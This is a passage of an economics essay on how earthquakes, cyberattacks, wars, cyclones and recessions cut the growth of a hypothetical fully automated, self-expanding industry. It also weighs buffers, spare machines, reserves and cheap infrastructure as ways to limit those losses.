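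Other chip plants have recovered much faster. After the earthquake of 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, the chipmaker TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. TSMC put its losses from a weaker earthquake in January 2025 at about NT$5.3 billion, less than one day's revenue.

Companies can shorten stoppages by learning from earlier ones. Toyota's Japanese plants stopped for nearly two months after the 2011 earthquake. The company then made more of its parts interchangeable, spread out production and asked suppliers of specialised parts to hold extra stock. When earthquakes struck Japan in 2016 and 2019, its stoppages lasted two weeks or less, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. Those earthquakes were weaker, so preparation can't be the only reason the stoppages were shorter.

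A disruption can stop one firm completely but cut its industry's output by only a fraction. A cyberattack halted all production at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, from 1 September 2025. The first lines restarted after 37 days, and output was back to normal within about eleven weeks. British car production that September was about 27% lower than a year earlier, and manufacturing as a whole lost a much smaller share of its output.

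### Robots

Makers of industrial robot arms commonly advertise a mean time between failures of tens of thousands of hours. An arm that failed once in 50,000 hours and took two days to repair would have an availability of 99.9%. But advertised figures don't show how arms perform in factories, and they usually cover only the arm. A working robot also needs a gripper, cables, sensors, software and a supply of parts, and a fault in any of these can stop it. Even if each arm were available 99.9% of the time, a line of 50 arms with no stocks of parts between them would run only about 95% of the time.

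Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. In late 2025 the American company Figure reported on an eleven-month trial at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Its targets were to place over 99% of the parts correctly and to finish each shift without human intervention. Figure reported that the robots' forearms failed most often.

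To calculate availability from running hours, one also needs to know how many hours the robots were supposed to work, how often they stopped and how long each stop lasted. The 1,250 hours average about 26 a week over the eleven months, but the robots didn't work full shifts from the start, so the low average doesn't mean they were broken the rest of the time. Agility Robotics, which makes another humanoid, has reported that its robots moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse, but availability can't be calculated from that figure alone either.

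A trial of this length also couldn't prove high reliability. If a robot ran for 1,250 hours without failing, and failures strike at random at a constant rate, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its mean time between failures is at least about 420 hours, or two and a half weeks of continuous work. A robot at that lower limit would be available about 95% of the time if each repair took a day. Showing with the same confidence that the mean time between failures is at least 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots could run that many hours in two weeks, but the test would reveal little about parts that wear out after a year.

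A broken robot may matter less than a broken machine tool, because another robot of the same model can take its place. If 5% of humanoids were always out of service, a factory could maintain full output by owning about 5% more of them. It would then bear the cost of the extra robots rather than lose 5% of its output.

### Whole-industry figures

Statistics on factory use cover entire industries, but most of the idle capacity they record does not come from disruptions. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts US manufacturing at 75.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, below the average of 78.2% since 1972. Factories often produce less than they could because customers don't want more. In the recession year of 2009, use fell to 63.4% of capacity even though the factories were mostly undamaged. An industry that put all its output back into its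 own growth would not have capacity sitting idle for lack of customers.

The figures still limit how much capacity disruptions could have taken. At the peak of the 1994–95 boom, manufacturers were using 84.6% of their capacity, leaving 15.4% idle for all reasons. If disruptions took 12% of capacity, they would account for more than three-quarters of that idle share, leaving very little for weak orders or too few workers. This makes 12% look too high for an industry as a whole, but it doesn't disprove the figure, because disruptions may have been unusually rare during the boom or may have become more frequent since.

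A U.S. Census Bureau survey comes closer to separating disruptions from weak demand. According to *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, the Bureau asks plants for the value of their actual production, what they could produce at full capacity and in a national emergency, and why they are producing less than they could. However, the results on reasons count plants rather than lost output. A plant that lost one day to a missing part can tick the same box as one that lost the whole quarter, and plants can tick several boxes. The answers can show whether shortages are becoming more common, but not the share of time lost to them.

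The average American electricity customer went without power for about 11 hours, or 0.13% of the year, in 2024, when there were severe hurricanes. Excluding major storms and similar events, the figure was about two hours, or 0.02%. These averages cover homes as well as factories, and they count only the outage itself. If a factory lost ten hours of production for each hour without power, 11 hours of outages would lose it about 1.3% of the year's production. Chip plants like those in Texas can lose even more production per hour of outage.

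The worst supply-chain events also look smaller when compared with industry as a whole. The five events of 2018 that Lund and George mention affected more than 2,000 sites. If 2,000 sites had produced nothing for 25 weeks, and the world had only 100,000 factories of similar size, the loss would have been about 1% of that year's capacity. The world has far more factories than that, though the affected sites may have been larger than average. Even after the 2011 earthquake, Japan's industry lost only about four days' worth of output in April.

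Judging by these figures, a large industrial economy probably loses around 1% of its capacity or less to halts of a week or more in an ordinary year, and perhaps a few per cent in a very bad one. This is a rough estimate from scattered evidence, and it may be too low for a self-expanding industry, which would have fewer idle plants to make up for the stopped ones.

### Causes that automation would change

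A fully automated industry would avoid some of the disruptions in these records, such as the 2019 strike at General Motors and outbreaks of disease among workers. Financial crises and falling demand, which McKinsey counts among its shocks, would matter less if the industry mainly supplied itself. It would still face earthquakes, floods, fires and power cuts.

Cyberattacks would probably matter more in an automated industry. The McKinsey Global Institute expects automated plants to cope better with pandemics and heat waves but says they may be more vulnerable to cyberattacks. The past frequency of these attacks is a poor guide to the future, because attackers change their methods and an automated industry would give them more to attack. The number of new variants of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, doubled between 2018 and 2019.

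The largest possible attacks have no measured frequency. McKinsey's researchers list an attack on systems that the whole economy shares, such as the internet or payment networks, among the shocks that have not yet happened on a large scale. They estimate that a week-long disruption of several thousand companies would cost more than $1 trillion, compared with about $4 billion for the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. They extrapolated the larger figure from much smaller incidents by multiplying an average company's losses per minute of internet downtime. There is also no record of how long an industry would take to recover if all its robots ran on the same software.

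## Whether industry catches up after disasters and wars

Lande's catastrophe formula assumes that after a shock, an industry resumes its old growth rate but never makes up the loss. A real economy might instead grow unusually fast until it returns to the path it was on before the shock, or it might grow more slowly for good.

### What each path does to long-run growth

Only the part of a loss that lasts affects the long-run growth rate. If the industry eventually regains a share *c* of each logarithmic loss, the formula becomes

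long-run growth rate = r + (1 − c) × λ × ln(1 − δ)

If industry catches up fully, *c* is 1 and shocks do not change the doubling time, although the industry is smaller on average because it is often still recovering. If each shock also slows later growth, the slowdowns add up and there is no constant long-run rate. The table applies this to the reference case, with a loss of 10% of capital every five years on average.

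| What happens after each shock | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Added days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry regains the whole loss | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Industry regains half the loss | 0.689 | 1.005 | 6 |
| Loss lasts | 0.679 | 1.021 | 11 |
| Loss lasts and growth falls by 0.01: first decade | 0.669 | 1.036 | 17 |
| Loss lasts and growth falls by 0.01: second decade | 0.649 | 1.068 | 28 |

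A temporary slowdown in growth counts as a lasting loss. If growth is half a percentage point lower for 15 years, the economy ends up about 7% smaller than it would have been, the same as after a sudden 7% loss.

### Why an economy might catch up

In textbook growth models, economies catch up because disasters usually destroy more machines than workers. Each surviving machine then has more labour to work with, so replacing the lost ones adds more output than usual. Near the old trend, the gap closes at a yearly rate of

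(1 − α) × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. For an ordinary economy with α of one-third, growth of 3% and depreciation of 5%, half the gap closes in 13 years.

In the growth equation for a self-expanding industry, α is 1 because robots are part of the capital and output rises in proportion to it. This makes the rate of catch-up zero, so lasting losses are built into the model. If a tenth of output depended on something that survived the shock and kept growing on schedule, such as a library of designs, α would be 0.9. Industry would then close half of any gap in about nine years, which is too slow to help much during an industrial explosion.

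Economists have also suggested that disasters could leave an economy better off. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) describes the "build back better" hypothesis, in which modern equipment replaces outdated equipment that the disaster destroyed. A self-expanding industry would gain little this way, because more than half of its machines would be less than a year old.

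### Lasting losses after recessions and crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, tested for catch-up by estimating how crises affect output over the following years in a large set of rich and poor countries, and found no significant rebound after financial crises. In a later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they put the persistent loss of output at 5% for balance-of-payments crises, 10% for banking crises and 15% when both happen together, based on 190 countries. They also found, with data from 1974 to 2012, that all types of recession leave lasting losses. Hsiang and Jina quote lower figures from the 2008 article, 4% ten years after a currency crisis and 7.5% ten years after a banking crisis.

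The 2018 summary reports that countries do not typically boom before crises and recessions, which counts against the objection that the trend before a crisis was only an unsustainable boom. Teulings and Zubanov showed in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth* that standard estimates of this kind are very sensitive to assumptions about how output evolves. They used a more robust method on 99 countries from 1974 to 2001 and still found a loss of around 10% after an average banking crisis, with little sign of recovery.

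*Global Shocks, Institutional Development, and Trade Restrictions* (Aizenman, Ito and colleagues, 2025) examined 419 recessions in 101 economies between 1990 and 2022 and found that deeper recessions led to stronger recoveries. In politically stable countries, each extra percentage point of decline went with about 0.9 points more recovery over the next year. This does not contradict the previous paragraph, because the paper measured recovery from the lowest point of the recession, not against the old trend.

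On average, output fell by 6.8% over about 13 months, then rose by 6.6% in the first year of recovery and 9.6% over two years. If output would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it was about 10% below trend at the lowest point and about 6% below it both one and two years later. By this rough comparison, output closed about a third of the gap in the first year and no more in the second. The averages include the many recessions of 2020, when lockdowns idled factories without destroying them.

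Lower investment explains much of the lasting loss. Cerra, Hakamada and Lama (2021) identify it as the key factor after financial crises. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found that weak investment was a major cause of decade-long output losses, even in countries without a banking crisis of their own. An industry that automatically reinvested its output would avoid this cause of loss.

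Growth may also have slowed permanently after 2008. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Is recovery a myth* reports both a one-time drop in output and a lasting decline in its growth rate, which it attributes largely to weak productivity. However, productivity may have slowed for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

Civil wars are a closer match for destructive shocks than financial crises, which destroy no machines. Cerra and Saxena found a partial rebound after civil wars, and Hsiang and Jina quote a remaining loss of 3% after ten years. Some catch-up therefore seems to happen when a shock damages physical capital.

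### Lasting losses after cyclones

Storms are better evidence than wars or crises because economic conditions do not influence when storms strike. Hsiang and Jina used weather records to reconstruct every country's exposure to about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They compared each country's growth before and after storms, allowing for the country's own trend and for events that affected all countries in the same year.

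Hsiang and Jina found that growth was slightly lower for about 15 years after a cyclone and did not rebound within 20. A year in the top tenth for cyclone wind exposure left income per person 7.4% below its previous trend two decades later, and a year in the top hundredth left it 14.9% below. Both rich and poor countries had these losses. Hsiang and Jina also note that frequent cyclones affect growth in almost the same way as a higher rate of depreciation.

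Some implications of Hsiang and Jina's estimates are hard to believe. In their simulations, cyclones account for a 6.2-point difference in yearly growth between China and the Philippines, which is more than the actual difference of 5.6 points. China's economic reforms presumably explain some of the actual gap. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about the simulations.

Bakkensen and Barrage (2019), in *Climate Shocks, Cyclones, and Economic Growth*, repeated two earlier types of analysis with the same data for 1970 to 2015. In comparisons between countries, those with more frequent storms grew faster, at least up to a point. Within individual countries, storms lowered growth in the year they struck, but this effect was clear only in a sample of 116 countries with fuller economic records. In the full sample of 182 countries, most estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

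Bakkensen and Barrage argue that both results can be true. A storm destroys capital, but the constant risk of storms encourages people to save more, which can raise average growth. In this comparison they did not test Hsiang and Jina's 20-year losses, though they mention several other studies that found persistent losses. The published version of their paper, *Climate Shocks, Cyclones and Economic Growth* (2026), finds that changes in cyclone risk from climate change would have negative but mostly modest effects on growth.

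The lasting losses in Hsiang and Jina's study are larger than one would expect from the physical damage. In Bakkensen and Barrage's data, a storm at the 95th percentile destroys only 2.8% of a country's capital. If lasting losses were 2.5 times the direct damage on a logarithmic scale, the 10% shocks in the reference case would add 29 days to the doubling time instead of 11. The 29-day figure is probably too pessimistic for an automated industry. One explanation for the extra loss is that people rebuild their homes with money they would otherwise have invested, and an automated industry would not have that expense.

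### Bombed cities

During the Second World War, American bombing destroyed nearly half of all buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein compared how Japanese cities grew during and after the war to see whether the most heavily damaged ones stayed smaller. They found that even very large temporary shocks had little effect on a city's long-run size. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of such studies, the bombed cities returned to their prewar population trends in about two decades.

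The review describes mixed results elsewhere. West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. Bombing had damaged both parts of the country, so the difference probably has more to do with postwar policy than with the scale of destruction.

Recovery may also depend on whether people expect it. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. In their model, people returned to the centre because of the advantages of locating near other people and businesses. The model also has an outcome with a different layout, so recovery was not inevitable.

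These studies measure where people live, mostly the populations of cities relative to one another. A ruined city can regain its share of the population because people and materials arrive from less damaged places, even while the country as a whole remains below its old trend. If a shock struck every site, there would be no undamaged region to draw on. The studies are therefore good evidence that locations keep their advantages after a disaster, but weak evidence that a whole industry catches up.

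### German aircraft and fuel plants

German aircraft production in 1944 is a more direct test of industrial recovery. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), Allied raids in February damaged or destroyed 75% of the buildings in plants that made 90% of Germany's aircraft. Yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It reportedly accepted 39,807 over the whole year, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

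The German aircraft industry had a lot of unused capacity. Most plants had worked a single shift before 1944, according to *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), a blog post about the production records. The Survey found that machine tools often survived when the buildings around them did not. Managers moved the tools to smaller, scattered sites, and the government concentrated on fighters, which are quicker to build than bombers.

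The reported total may be too high. The blog post says that the Survey could not account for 17,000 of the aircraft and suggests that officials may have inflated the figures to please Hitler. If none of the 17,000 existed, production was about 22,000, well above the 1942 level but somewhat below the roughly 25,000 of 1943. But some of them may have been real and crashed or burned without a record. Either way, the figures don't show how many aircraft Germany would have built without the raids, so they can't establish that production returned to its old path.

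Synthetic fuel plants fared much worse. The Survey reports that bombers attacked Leuna, the largest of them, 22 times, and that it ran at an average of 9% of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war. Repair crews repeatedly restarted the plant, but new raids stopped it again. German production of synthetic aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Aircraft makers could spread out and add shifts, but fuel came from a few large plants that were hard to move, and the raids came faster than crews could finish repairs.

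### When rebuilding cannot keep up

In *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, Hallegatte and Hourcade (2005) present a model in which limited rebuilding capacity makes frequent disasters much more costly. They began with a standard growth model, matched it to the European Union's economy in 2001, and added delays in how prices, wages, employment and investment adjust.

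These delays make sudden shocks worse than gradual ones. When productivity in the model drops by 10% at once, unemployment rises by three percentage points within two years and investment falls by 30%. If the same drop takes 20 years, unemployment rises by only half a percentage point.

The model also limits how much the economy can spend on reconstruction. Losses stay moderate until disasters pass a combined threshold of frequency and severity, then rise sharply because new disasters strike before the economy has repaired the earlier damage. Hallegatte and Hourcade suggest this may partly explain why some poor countries with frequent disasters fail to develop.

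The losses rise so steeply because damaged areas have to wait their turn for repair. Suppose disasters strike a country at random, and its builders need a year to repair the damage from each one and work on one at a time. If repairs occupy the builders half the time, damaged areas wait an average of six months before work starts. At 90%, the average wait is four and a half years. If disasters average more than one a year, the backlog grows without limit.

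A self-expanding industry could rebuild far more quickly for its size than an ordinary economy. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output and invests a fifth of its output. Replacing 10% of its capital would take all of its investment for 18 months. In the reference case, the industry's surviving plants could replace the same share in 51 days. If damage is spread evenly across the industry, the only limit on rebuilding is the growth rate, which Lande's formula already includes.

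The limit returns if the damage falls on a part of the industry that is hard to replace. Suppose plants that make precision parts account for a fifth of all capital, and every other plant depends on those parts. If a disaster destroys half of the precision-parts plants, the industry loses 10% of its capital, but its output halves.

How quickly the industry recovers depends on what the remaining factories can make. If all of their output can go into new precision plants, the industry regains its earlier size in about nine weeks, ignoring wear, compared with seven weeks after an evenly spread loss of 10%. But if only the usual fifth of output can go into precision plants, recovery takes more than ten months, as long as if the disaster had destroyed half of the whole industry. A factory that makes only solar panels can't help replace a gearbox plant, so an industry of highly specialised factories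 could easily face such a limit on rebuilding.

### Countries with unstable growth

Another way to look for lasting damage is to compare countries with steady and unsteady growth. *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link between Volatility and Growth* (Ramey and Ramey, 1995) compared 92 countries, and also a separate sample of rich ones. Countries with more volatile growth grew more slowly, and the link became stronger when the paper controlled for standard influences on growth, such as education and investment. In the larger sample, countries whose standard deviation of growth was one percentage point higher grew about 0.2 percentage points less per year.

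Volatility drag is much too small to explain the effect Ramey and Ramey found. For a country whose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the drag (half the variance) is only 0.08 points. If the standard deviation rose to 5 points, the drag would increase by less than 0.05 points, about a quarter of that effect.

Policy and investment probably explain much of the remaining link between volatility and slow growth. Ramey and Ramey found that volatility caused by erratic government spending was also associated with lower growth. Firms in an unstable economy may delay long projects or choose equipment that suits the wrong conditions, so the quality of investment can fall even if the total does not. Slow growth may also cause instability, or weak institutions might cause both.

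Later studies suggest that the link between volatility and growth depends on circumstances. Kose, Prasad and Terrones (2005), in *Growth and Volatility in an Era of Globalization*, found a generally negative relationship over four decades, though it changed considerably after countries opened up to trade and foreign finance. *Volatility and Growth* attributes most of the harm to large recessions rather than ordinary ups and downs. Some studies have found that volatile countries grow faster. Applying Ramey and Ramey's figure to an automated industry would be a mistake, because the figure reflects the behaviour of governments, lenders and investors as well as compounding.

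### An industry with no savings to spare

An ordinary economy can rebuild faster by consuming less. One that invests 22% of its output, like the European Union in Hallegatte and Hourcade's model, could double its investment by cutting consumption by 28%. A self-expanding industry that already reinvests nearly everything has little consumption to cut, so every machine it sends to a ruined site is one it can't use to expand elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to assume that most of a loss would be permanent for such an industry, even though some economies have partly caught up after wars.

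The industry might still recover some of the loss by reusing what the shock leaves behind. A fire that destroys a factory may spare its foundations, power lines and some of its robots, and copies of the designs would exist elsewhere. The share δ in Lande's formula should therefore be the cost of restoring production, which can be lower than the value of what was destroyed. If a shock destroys 10% of the capital but restoring production costs only 6%, shocks every five years add between six and seven days to the doubling time instead of 11 days.

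A prepared site can also save time. Suppose new factories take six months to open, as in the build-lag example, but a rebuilt one takes three. At that example's growth rate of 0.52, opening three months early makes a factory worth about 14% more. The gain offsets roughly an eighth of the original loss.

Efforts to prevent another disaster could slow growth permanently. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* counts the scattering of plants among the most important effects of the bombing of Germany. Scattered plants need more transport and are harder to coordinate. If a self-expanding industry spread out after an attack and its gross rate fell from 0.80 to 0.79, its doubling time would rise by only five days. But after about ten years, the industry would be as far behind as if it had lost 10% of its capital once.

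## When spare capacity and faster repair raise growth

Besides spreading out its plants, an industry can protect itself with stocks of parts, spare machines and repair crews. These use capital that could have gone into new factories, so they raise growth only if the extra running time produces more new capital than ordinary plants of the same value would.

Let x be the share of capital that goes into protection. The remaining 1 − x does all the producing, but everything wears out, so

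growth rate = A × a × (1 − x) − d

Protection raises growth if it increases A proportionally more than it reduces productive capital. An industry that already runs 98% of the time can gain only about 2% by preventing stoppages, so tying up more than 2% of its capital to prevent them would slow its growth.

### The best size of a buffer

A buffer is a stock of inputs that lets production continue while a supplier is stopped. If the buffer lasts for a time b, the plant stops only when the supplier takes longer than b to recover. If recovery times are exponentially distributed with mean R, this happens with probability e^(−b/R). The supplier then needs a further R to recover on average, because the expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long it has already been stopped. The buffer therefore multiplies the average time lost by e^(−b/R).

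Let m be a year's use of the input as a share of capital, and f the number of stoppages per year of running. One more day of buffer ties up m/365 of the capital and reduces output by that proportion. It also saves a day of production in every stoppage that outlasts the buffer, which increases running time by f × e^(−b/R) / 365. The extra day pays if

f × e^(−b/R) > m

Before any buffer is added, b is zero, so the first day of buffer is worth adding if the number of stoppages per running year, f, exceeds m. Further days are worth adding until the two sides are equal, at b = R × ln(f/m).

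If an input with m = 0.02 has a supplier that stops once every four running years (f = 0.25) and takes a month to recover, the best buffer is about 2.5 months' supply. This ties up 0.4% of capital and prevents 92% of the lost time, which would be 2% without a buffer.

| Buffer | Capital tied up | Time lost | Days added to doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.04% | 8.6 |
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.75% | 3.8 |
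| 2.5 months | 0.4% | 0.17% | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 1.0% | 0.01% | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 2.0% | almost none | 8.5 |

A year's supply would prevent nearly every stoppage and leave the industry growing no faster than if it had no buffer.

Retailers face the same problem. *Inventory systems with stochastic demand and supply* finds that a shop with an unreliable supplier should balance the cost of holding stock against the risk of running out, much as a newspaper seller does when deciding how many copies to order. According to *Infinite‐horizon models for inventory control under yield uncertainty and disruptions* (2012), models of a single ordering period give misleading results about disruptions, so a longer horizon is needed.

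The best buffer size depends heavily on the exponential assumption. In the earlier example, where nine halts in ten last a week and the tenth lasts 34 weeks, the mean is still about a month, but a 2.5-month buffer removes less than half of the lost time. The general rule is to add stock until the chance that a stoppage outlasts it falls to m/f, here 8%. That chance is 10% for any buffer between one week and 34 weeks, so the best buffer is 34 weeks of stock, which ties up 1.3% of capital.

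The calculation also assumes that buffers refill between stoppages. Mogre (2025), in *Inventory Control under Supplier Disruption Risk*, proved that when each order arrives in full or not at all, the cheapest policy is always to order enough to bring stock back up to a fixed target. But the supplier needs spare capacity to fill such orders. If it can produce only 10% more than the plant uses, replacing one month's stock takes ten months, and there is nearly a one in five chance that another stoppage begins before the stock is replaced.

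### Why fast growth makes idle capital dearer

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, Binder puts today's real interest rate at about 5%. At that rate, an ordinary firm that holds $100 of parts for a year gives up about $5, plus any loss from wear. In the reference case, the same $100 invested in factories would have grown to $201 over that year.

The first day of buffer is worth holding if f exceeds m × (r + d)/a, where r is the return forgone. At an interest rate of 5%, this would be true for the plant in the example even if stoppages came only once in 270 running years. In the self-expanding industry, it is true only if they come more than once in 50 years. The best buffer would be over four months at the 5% interest rate, and is 2.5 months in the self-expanding industry.

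Faster machines also use up inputs faster, so a month's supply becomes a larger share of capital. Suppose better technology cuts the doubling time to two months, with the same amount of input per new machine. Then this share, m, rises from 0.02 to about 0.11, and the best buffer shrinks to less than four weeks, which prevents only 57% of the lost time. Very fast growth would therefore favour small buffers, unless stoppages also became shorter.

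Protection may slow growth less in the first few years than it does later. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* finds that saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the early build-out, because the industries that make machinery and metals can't expand any faster. Output that these industries can't use could go into shelters or stockpiles with little effect on growth. Stockpiling machine tools would still slow growth considerably, because the build-out is short of them.

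### Spare machines, second sites and repair crews

A spare machine passes the test easily when it can replace any of several identical machines. For example, a plant might need ten such machines working at once, each broken 2% of the time, and each spare might cost 1% of the plant's capital.

| Spares | Share of time plant runs | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 0.554 | 1.25 |
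| 1 | 98.0% | 0.677 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.683 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.676 | 1.03 |

The first spare shortens the doubling time by almost three months, the second shortens it by about three days, and the third lengthens it. If the machines share a design fault and break together, none of the spares helps much.

An idle copy of an entire factory would take up half of all capital, so it could raise growth only if the original ran less than half the time. A spare is much easier to justify for a small site that can halt everything else. If the only gearbox plant is down 2% of the time, a second one is worth building as long as it takes less than about 2% of the industry's capital. In an industry that doubles every year, the second plant is also idle only briefly, because growing demand for gearboxes will require it within about a year anyway. Building it in a different place from the first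 takes little extra capital.

A backup factory can make something else until it is needed, and if it can switch over, it needs only the extra tooling. *Dynamic Supply Disruptions*, by Saghafian and Van Oyen, describes how Ericsson, which makes telephone network equipment, writes contracts that identify a backup site in advance and weighs both the recovery time and the financial cost of a disruption.

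The same arithmetic applies to faster repair. With one stoppage every four years, cutting the recovery time from a month to two weeks raises running time by 1%, so it raises growth if the crews and their equipment take up less than 1% of capital. Sites can share crews, but then a stopped site may have to wait. If a crew takes a tenth as much capital as a site and needs a month for each repair, the best arrangement is roughly one crew for every 15 sites. The crew would be idle more than two-thirds of the time, but this keeps waits short. With 40 sites per crew, a stopped site would wait well over a month on average before work began.

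Walls, sprinklers and stronger buildings reduce how much capital is destroyed, not how long it sits idle. Losing 10% of capital every five years lowers the reference growth rate by 0.021 per year, so even protection that prevented all of these losses would be worth building only if it used no more than 2.6% of capital.

### How much to put at risk

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly described in 1956, gives the share of their money a gambler should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, the same quantity that sets a typical history's doubling time. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet does best by staking 20% each time, which makes the money grow by about 2% per bet. Staking 40% makes it shrink slightly, even though each bet is favourable.

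For a self-expanding industry, the stake is the capital in working plants and the money held back is a protected reserve. Suppose disasters that destroy every working plant strike λ times a year, but spare a sealed store holding a share x of the capital. Then

long-run growth rate = a × (1 − x) − d + λ × ln(x)

Growth is highest when the reserve's share of capital, x, equals λ/a. If such a disaster comes once in 50 years, the best reserve is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5% of capital, and growth is 0.61 per year. Halving or doubling the reserve lowers growth by less than 0.01 per year. With no reserve, the industry ends at the first disaster.

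For smaller disasters, the best reserve is usually zero. If each disaster destroys a share δ of the working plants, holding back the first machine raises growth only if λ × δ/(1 − δ) exceeds a. To meet this condition, disasters that destroy half the plants would have to strike more often than once every 15 months, and disasters that destroy 90% more often than once every 11 years. A stored machine produces nothing in years without a disaster, and in the reference case that lost output outweighs the benefit of having a reserve.

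The parallel fits reserves better than buffers. The best buffer comes almost entirely from average time lost, with hardly any role for the logarithm.

*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (2015) applies growth-based reasoning to insurance. An industry that loses half its capital once a decade loses an average of 5% a year, but it would grow faster in the long run if it could pay an insurer up to 6.9% a year to replace what it loses. However, the insurer would have to provide real machines, and if the industry makes up most of the economy, no one outside it is large enough to supply them.

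Gamblers seldom know the true odds, and betting too much is dangerous. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) calls staking only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends a very effective and widely adopted remedy. This remedy works poorly for the industry with the 2.5% reserve. The gambler with a 60% chance keeps about three-quarters of the growth after halving the stake, but the industry would lose more than half of its growth, because halving its stake would mean leaving about half of its capital in storage.

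### Cheap, short-lived infrastructure

If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years. The machine would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its working life. Binder concludes that a fast-growing economy should build cheaper things that wear out sooner.

In the growth equation, a new design that cuts the capital needed per unit of output by 10% raises the gross rate from 0.80 to 0.89 per year. Growth improves as long as depreciation stays below 0.19 per year, so the average life of equipment could fall from ten years to a little over five. A firm paying 5% interest would reject the same design if it shortened the average life to less than eight and a half years.

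Binder calculates that such redesigns could raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 per year, with about half of the gain coming from buildings and other structures. The limits on how much cheaper each kind of capital can be made are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Some items allow little savings. A foundation, for example, has to carry its load even if the building will soon come down.

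The calculation includes faster wear but not random breakdowns. Few machines in a young stock would reach old age anyway, so the bigger risk is that cheaper parts and thinner safety margins cause more early failures. If the 10% cheaper design raises depreciation to 0.15, growth improves from 0.70 to 0.74, but an extra 4.4% of idle time would cancel the gain. In a chain of 50 interdependent stages with no buffers, about eight extra hours of breakdowns per stage per year would cause that much idle time.

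Flimsier buildings could also cancel the gain. If an earthquake every five years destroyed about 26% of capital instead of 10%, the industry would grow no faster than with the sturdier design.

Cheap machines are cheap to keep as spares, and two fragile machines can be more reliable than one sturdy machine that costs as much as both. An industry with short-lived equipment can also correct a bad mix of capital quickly, because it replaces so much each year. In a model by Rice, the stock of AI hardware closes half of any gap in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. Cheap infrastructure is probably better for stages with many interchangeable machines, and durable infrastructure for the few sites where a failure can stop all production.

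### Danger and the will to reinvest

Disruptions can also slow growth by changing how much people choose to reinvest. Part 2 of Binder's series suggests that people would save less in a world where existential risk made the future feel uncertain. A high chance of catastrophe raises the discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future benefits, because the benefits may never arrive. In the textbook savings rule,

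growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

where r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With r = 0.70, ρ = 0.02 and η = 1.5, the doubling time is 1.53 years. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything raises ρ to 0.03 and adds eight days, about as much as halting every site for a month every four years. A 10% chance adds more than three months, even in histories where the catastrophe never happens.

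It is unclear whether people would behave this way. Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of savings in such a fast-changing economy, and expects a military build-up or geopolitical race to raise reinvestment instead.

### Shared shocks and rivals

Buffers work best when one supplier stops and the rest of the industry carries on. If an earthquake or a faulty software update stops every maker of an input for three months, all the plants use up their 2.5-month buffers and halt at the same time. When supply resumes, they all reorder at once. Suppliers with 10% spare capacity would need 25 months to refill the buffers, and with one stoppage every four years on average, there is a 40% chance of another in that time. Stocks of parts don't help during a blackout that halts the plants themselves.

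Something like this happened as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Businesses with complex supply chains could not restore their inventories to the best levels because supply outages kept disrupting production, according to Caiza's *Optimal Ordering Policies for Supply Networks with Disruptions*. So the 92% reduction in lost time is an upper estimate for any input whose suppliers tend to fail together.

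Competition may also discourage protection against disruptions. Binder notes that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. Davidson and Hadshar think a fast leader could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In an interview with the research group Forethought, Binder also said that competition makes it hard to sustain a policy of slow growth.

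A race shouldn't much change how much rivals invest in buffers and spare machines. An industry with thousands of sites has stoppages every day, so a rival that skipped worthwhile buffers would fall behind almost immediately. But a race does tempt rivals to skip protection against rare disasters. If one rival holds the 2.5% reserve against the once-in-50-years disaster and the other doesn't, then over a five-year race the unprotected rival has a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster and finishing about 10% larger, and a 10% chance of losing everything.

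Financial markets have a similar problem. In the model from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), investors with accurate beliefs would eventually drive out the others if everyone lived forever. Because lives are finite, they die before their accuracy pays off, and investors who were merely lucky can stay rich and set market prices. If an industrial race lasts only a few years, its winner may likewise be a country or company that took a bad risk and was lucky.

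## Doubling times recalculated with disruptions

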